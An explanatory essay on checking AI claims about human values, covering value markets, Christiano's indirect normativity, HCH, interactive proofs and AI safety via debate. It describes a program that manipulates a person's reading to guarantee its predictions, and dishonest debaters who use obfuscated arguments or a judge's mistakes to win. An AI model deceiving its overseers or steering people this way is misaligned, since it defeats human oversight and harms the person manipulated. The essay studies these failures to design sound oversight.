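| payoff | a dollar if the sentence is true | a dollar if people uphold the judgement |
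| plausible world | an assignment of true and false consistent with what has been proved | a set of judgements consistent with those already settled |

The payoff is the hardest part to carry over, and the trader is the easiest. A sound proof stays valid, but people sometimes withdraw judgements they considered settled. Suppose a critic pays 60 cents for a share in "this practice is wrong". People settle on the view that it is wrong, and the share pays a dollar, but ten years later they change their minds. Letting the critic keep the dollar rewards it for predicting a mistake, while making it return the dollar means that no bet is ever final and nobody can determine what any trader is worth.

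The construction of a logical inductor depends on this permanence. Its budgeter limits each trader's losses by checking every world that is still plausible, which works because new proofs can only remove worlds. If withdrawing a judgement could bring worlds back, a trader that had stayed within its limit might turn out to have exceeded it.

A defender could reply that logical induction doesn't need every bet to settle. A sentence that nobody ever proves or refutes still has a price, and its links to settled sentences constrain that price. Values might work similarly. If people have settled that torturing someone for fun is wrong, any principle that permits it is refuted, and a critic who sold shares in the principle at 40 cents keeps the money. Moral philosophers already test principles against clear cases in much the same way.

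This seems to be the best argument for the analogy, and it may be enough to rule out many bad principles. But it leaves open most of the questions people wanted to use the ideal to answer. Ana's two books both condemn torture, so this settled case doesn't help decide between them. The record would need more settled judgements to favour one, and the people who keep it would have to decide whose to include.

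One could instead drop the payoff and ask only that nobody can extract money from a person's preferences. Suppose someone will pay a dollar to swap A for B, another to swap B for C and a third to swap C for A. A trader can take 3 dollars from them each time they go around the cycle. With three options there are eight possible patterns of strict preference between pairs, and only two of them are cycles like this. The other six are consistent rankings, some of which put the worst option first. This criterion would therefore rule out cyclic preferences but could not distinguish good values from consistent bad ones.

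Abram Demski's research agenda "Learning Normativity" (2020) assumes there is no final payoff. He observes that people learn norms, such as those of correct language, although no teacher or rule book is infallible. He wants a learner that can treat any feedback as something that might be mistaken, including feedback about how to interpret feedback. This suits values better than relying on a theorem prover, because it lets people correct judgements they had considered settled. The agenda describes what such a learner should be able to do, but it would take further work to turn that description into a criterion that someone could prove a program meets.

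Traders could also bet on something that will be settled by a fixed date, such as whether Ana will say a year from now that she is glad she left her money to strangers. Traders who understand her would profit when the price was wrong, and her answer would settle the bet. But the prices could affect her answer. Suppose an assistant gives Ana book P first whenever the price is above 50 cents and book Q first whenever it is below. If the price is 99 cents, she becomes certain that she should leave her money to strangers, and the share pays out. If it is 1 cent, she becomes certain that she should leave it to her family, and the share doesn't pay out. Both prices are accurate, so no trader could make much money from either. A program that set the prices and chose her reading could therefore have a nearly perfect record without learning anything about what she wanted at the start.

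## Checking answers about a deliberation too long to run

An assistant can steer someone like Ana because nobody has settled in advance what she will read. If someone specifies the person, the surroundings, the time allowed and everything else about the deliberation beforehand, the deliberation has a definite verdict, even if no computer could finish computing it. We still need a way to check a program's claim about that verdict without running the deliberation.

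### A precise definition of extrapolated values

Christiano (2012) wrote such a specification in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Indirect normativity is Nick Bostrom's term for giving a machine a way to find out what is good instead of a list of good things. Christiano's definition combines a mathematical model of one person's brain with an imaginary room that contains an unlimited computer. The person can use the computer to make the room pleasant, create colleagues and simulate whole worlds. The machine should pursue the values that the person eventually settles on.

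Christiano presented this as the first precise goal, to his knowledge, that would not obviously lead to terrible results if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares his proposal to defining a number as "the number of primes less than $2^{2^{100}}$", which is easy to state and very hard to calculate. It also objects that the modelling decisions are really moral decisions. For example, hunger makes people less charitable but also helps them sympathize with the hungry, and someone has to decide whether the simulated person feels it.

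Whether the verdict is uncomputable or just takes an enormous amount of computation depends on the imaginary computer. If the computer cuts off every program after a million years, and the person must answer by a fixed date, the verdict is computable. But one contributor to the discussion of Christiano's summary, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, wants the person to be able to run programs for any length of time, which rules out a fixed cutoff. Some deliberations would then never end, and because of the halting problem, no program could identify all of them. Any deliberation that does end still has a computable verdict.

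A machine with this goal might be able to reason about the likely outcome of the deliberation without running it, as people do when they predict that the person would condemn torture. Another contributor doubts that the machine could always manage this. Suppose the definition contains a cryptographic hash of the person's brain scans, a short string from which nobody can feasibly recover the scans, and begins with a brute-force search for the originals. This definition picks out the same person and the same verdict, but a machine that had only the definition could not work out that torture is bad, so a definition can be precise and still be useless for deciding how to act.

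### A person who consults copies of themselves

Christiano later proposed HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which replaces one very long deliberation with many short ones. Hugh receives a question and may consult a machine, which answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, he consults copies of himself, who consult further copies. If each copy works for an hour and asks ten questions, a tree with 20 levels below the first Hugh contains more than $10^{20}$ copies. That is far too many to simulate in practice, although the answer is computable.

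Without a limit on depth, HCH can be uncomputable. Suppose the question is whether some Turing machine halts, and Hugh carries out one step and passes the rest to the next copy of himself. He gets an answer if the machine halts and waits forever if it doesn't, so no program can determine in every case whether HCH will answer.

This requires messages that can grow without limit, because the Turing machine's tape can. If every question has to fit in 1,000 bits, there are fewer than $2^{1001}$ possible questions, and any longer chain of copies must repeat one. If Hugh always treats the same question the same way, a chain that repeats a question will never produce an answer, and a program could detect this.

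*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* similarly distinguishes weak HCH, whose messages are short enough for Hugh to read, from strong HCH, whose messages can contain pointers to text of any length. It proves that strong HCH can decide any question that a program that always halts can decide. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* proves that weak HCH can decide any question that a program can decide in exponential time. Both proofs assume that Hugh can reliably carry out any polynomial-time calculation and that his machine answers perfectly.

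A comment on Christiano's post *Humans consulting HCH* describes how one could try to approach HCH by training a sequence of programs. The first version learns to predict Hugh's answers, and each later version learns from the one before. The target is the limit of this sequence, which would take infinitely many rounds of training to reach.

### One round of an interactive proof

The factors of 8,051 are a short certificate that anyone can check by multiplying. Many claims about huge calculations have no known certificate of this kind, but a weak verifier can still test some of them with an interactive proof, in which she questions a powerful prover she doesn't trust.

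Suppose the prover claims that the sum of xy + yz + xz over all eight ways of setting x, y and z to 0 or 1 is 7. The true sum is 6.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y and z only, written as a formula in x. The true formula is 4x + 1, which gives 1 when x is 0 and 5 when x is 1, for a total of 6.
2. The prover needs a formula whose two values add up to 7, so he sends 5x + 1.
3. The verifier confirms the total, then picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for x, say 10. The prover's formula gives 51, while the true one gives 41.
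4. The prover must now defend the claim that 10y + yz + 10z adds up to 51 over the four ways of setting y and z.

The false claim about eight cases has become a false claim about four. The prover could have sent a different false formula, but two different straight lines cross at most once, so the random number exposes him with probability at least 100/101. The verifier repeats this for y and z, then calculates one value of the original expression herself. Over the three rounds, the prover has at most about a 3% chance of escaping detection, and choosing from a wider range of numbers would reduce that chance. With 40 variables there would be about a trillion cases but only 40 rounds.

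Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. PSPACE is the set of problems that a program can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the question's length, however long the program runs.

The method needs an algebraic formula, because the verifier sets x to 10 even though the question was only about 0 and 1. Hugh can judge whether an argument is sound, but nobody has a formula for his judgement in which x could be set to 10. So checking a deliberation that depends on human judgement has to rely on ordinary questions and answers.

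### Narrowing a dispute by debate

A second prover can replace the algebra. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, who picks a winner. Each system tries only to win. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

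One example is counting primes. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to 26, so at least one is false. Bob disputes a false count, and Alice splits that half in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
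| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 90–91 | 1 | 0 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge does a few additions and then checks one number. Since 91 is 7 × 13, Alice loses. For the primes up to $2^{100}$, about 100 splits would be enough, whereas the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{50}$ steps.

Long deliberations can be split in the same way. Alice states where the simulated person's thinking stands at the halfway point and at the end, and Bob disputes one of the halves. Repeating this for about 100 rounds narrows a dispute over $10^{30}$ steps to one step, provided the deliberation involves no randomness and each intermediate state is small enough to write down. In the HCH tree with 20 levels, Bob disputes one of ten answers at each level, so after 20 rounds the dispute reaches a copy of Hugh who consults nobody.

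The general theorem is that for any problem L in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge H so that perfect play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof uses a standard fact about PSPACE, that a question q has the answer "yes" exactly when

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1$$

for some such H and a polynomial number of short statements x. Alice chooses $x_0$, Bob $x_1$, and so on. If the formula is true, Alice has a winning reply to everything Bob can do. If it is false, Bob has one to everything Alice can do. The alternation resembles the arithmetical hierarchy, but every statement has a limited length, so a program with enough time could try them all. A judge who reads only one side's evidence can settle only NP questions, which have certificates that are quick to check.

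Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect trained systems to solve all of PSPACE. In the discussion of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a critic argues that this undermines the safety case, which assumes perfect debaters. Physical machines presumably can't solve such hard problems, so nobody can build perfect debaters. The reply is that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful, much as engineers trust a learning algorithm more if it provably converges under ideal conditions. That is a reason to prefer debate to a method that fails even with perfect players, but it doesn't show how imperfect the players can be before the verdicts go wrong.

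### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano identified one way imperfect players can fail, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into parts, only one of which is false, and neither debater can feasibly work out which one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives primality testing as an example. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She argues that it has no divisor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob can be sure that she is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number is composite without revealing its factors. But he doesn't know where the factor is, so he can only guess which half to dispute, and guess again each time that half is split. Reaching a single number takes about 1,000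 splits, and his chance of guessing right every time is about $2^{-1000}$. The debate almost certainly ends with Alice defending something true, so the judge decides in her favour. The 2018 theorem doesn't cover this case because a perfect Bob would know the factors.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs to simulate only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side can simulate exponentially many. The protocols also cover systems that behave randomly, assuming that small changes in the probabilities of the judge's answers would change the outcome's probability only moderately. They apply to a narrower range of questions, because an honest debater with polynomial time can defend only conclusions reachable in polynomial time and can't retrace a deliberation of $10^{30}$ steps.

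In prover-estimator debate, Alice divides her claim into parts as before, but Bob gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to name the false one. Alice then chooses a part and says whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. Suppose she offers 100 parts, one of them false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob gives each part 99%. Alice can't show that he is wrong about any of them, because she can't run any calculation that distinguishes these parts from parts that each have a 1% chance of being false. If the parts were independent, Bob's probabilities would imply only a 37% chance that all 100 are true, so her argument doesn't establish its conclusion.

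The proof has to stop small errors in Bob's probabilities from building up. If Alice obfuscates again in the next round, his probability is off by at most $1/q^2$, where q is the number of parts. With 100 parts, errors of this size would add up to at most one percentage point. The proof shows that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent. It assumes that the claim is stable, which roughly means that slight errors about the parts do not greatly change the probability of the whole. This assumption is a serious restriction for moral deliberation, where a long argument may depend on every step.

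### Evidence from experiments, and the judge's own mistakes

Irving and colleagues ran a small test of debate on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, and two agents competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. However, the agents couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed, which made judging much easier than it would be with arguments in words.

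Experiments with verbal debates have had conflicting results. They used questions about short stories that the debaters could read. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave judges limited time with the story and found no benefit from debate, while a 2023 study found that debate improved accuracy on the same set of questions. The later researchers attributed the difference to longer debates, judges who couldn't see the story at all, and judges who could question the debaters. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also hid the entire story from judges, and found that they were more accurate when the debaters had been trained through self-play.

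The researchers could score these judges because they already knew the digits and the answers about the stories, but nobody knows what a thousand years of reflection would conclude. Success on the stories is evidence about how judges would do on such a deliberation only if debates about the two fail in similar ways. The most worrying failures, such as an argument too complicated for anyone to refute, may be rare in questions about short stories.

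Even perfect debaters can't correct a judge who is wrong about the final point. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate believes that 91 is prime. Alice can claim 26 primes and put the extra one in whichever range contains 91. Bob correctly disputes that range every time, but the judge then decides against him. If Alice had honestly claimed 25, Bob could have won by leading the debate to 91 himself. The judge is right about 99 of the 100 numbers, but perfect play still leads to the wrong total because the outcome depends on what the judge believes.

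A judge of moral arguments will have beliefs like this, and a check as simple as multiplying 7 by 13 can't expose all of them. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judge's decisions, which adds a second source of error. An examiner can measure this second error by showing the same debates to the model and the person and comparing their decisions.

### Deliberations with no time limit

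These debate theorems concern computable questions, but a verifier can in principle confirm some facts that no program can decide. In 2020, Ji, Natarajan, Vidick, Wright and Yuen proved the theorem MIP* = RE. The verifier questions two provers who can't communicate but share entangled quantum particles, which let them coordinate their answers in ways that ordinary shared information doesn't allow. If a given program halts, the provers can always pass her test, and if it never halts, no strategy passes more than half the time. Her work depends only on the program's length, not on how long it runs. No such test can show that a program runs forever. A computer can search through larger and larger strategies for the provers, and will eventually find one that passes more than half the time if any exists. If there were also a test of this kind for running forever, a computer could solve the halting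 problem by running both searches side by side. The provers could therefore convince a verifier that the person in Christiano's imaginary room finishes deliberating and reaches a particular verdict, but no test of this kind could establish in general that the person never finishes.
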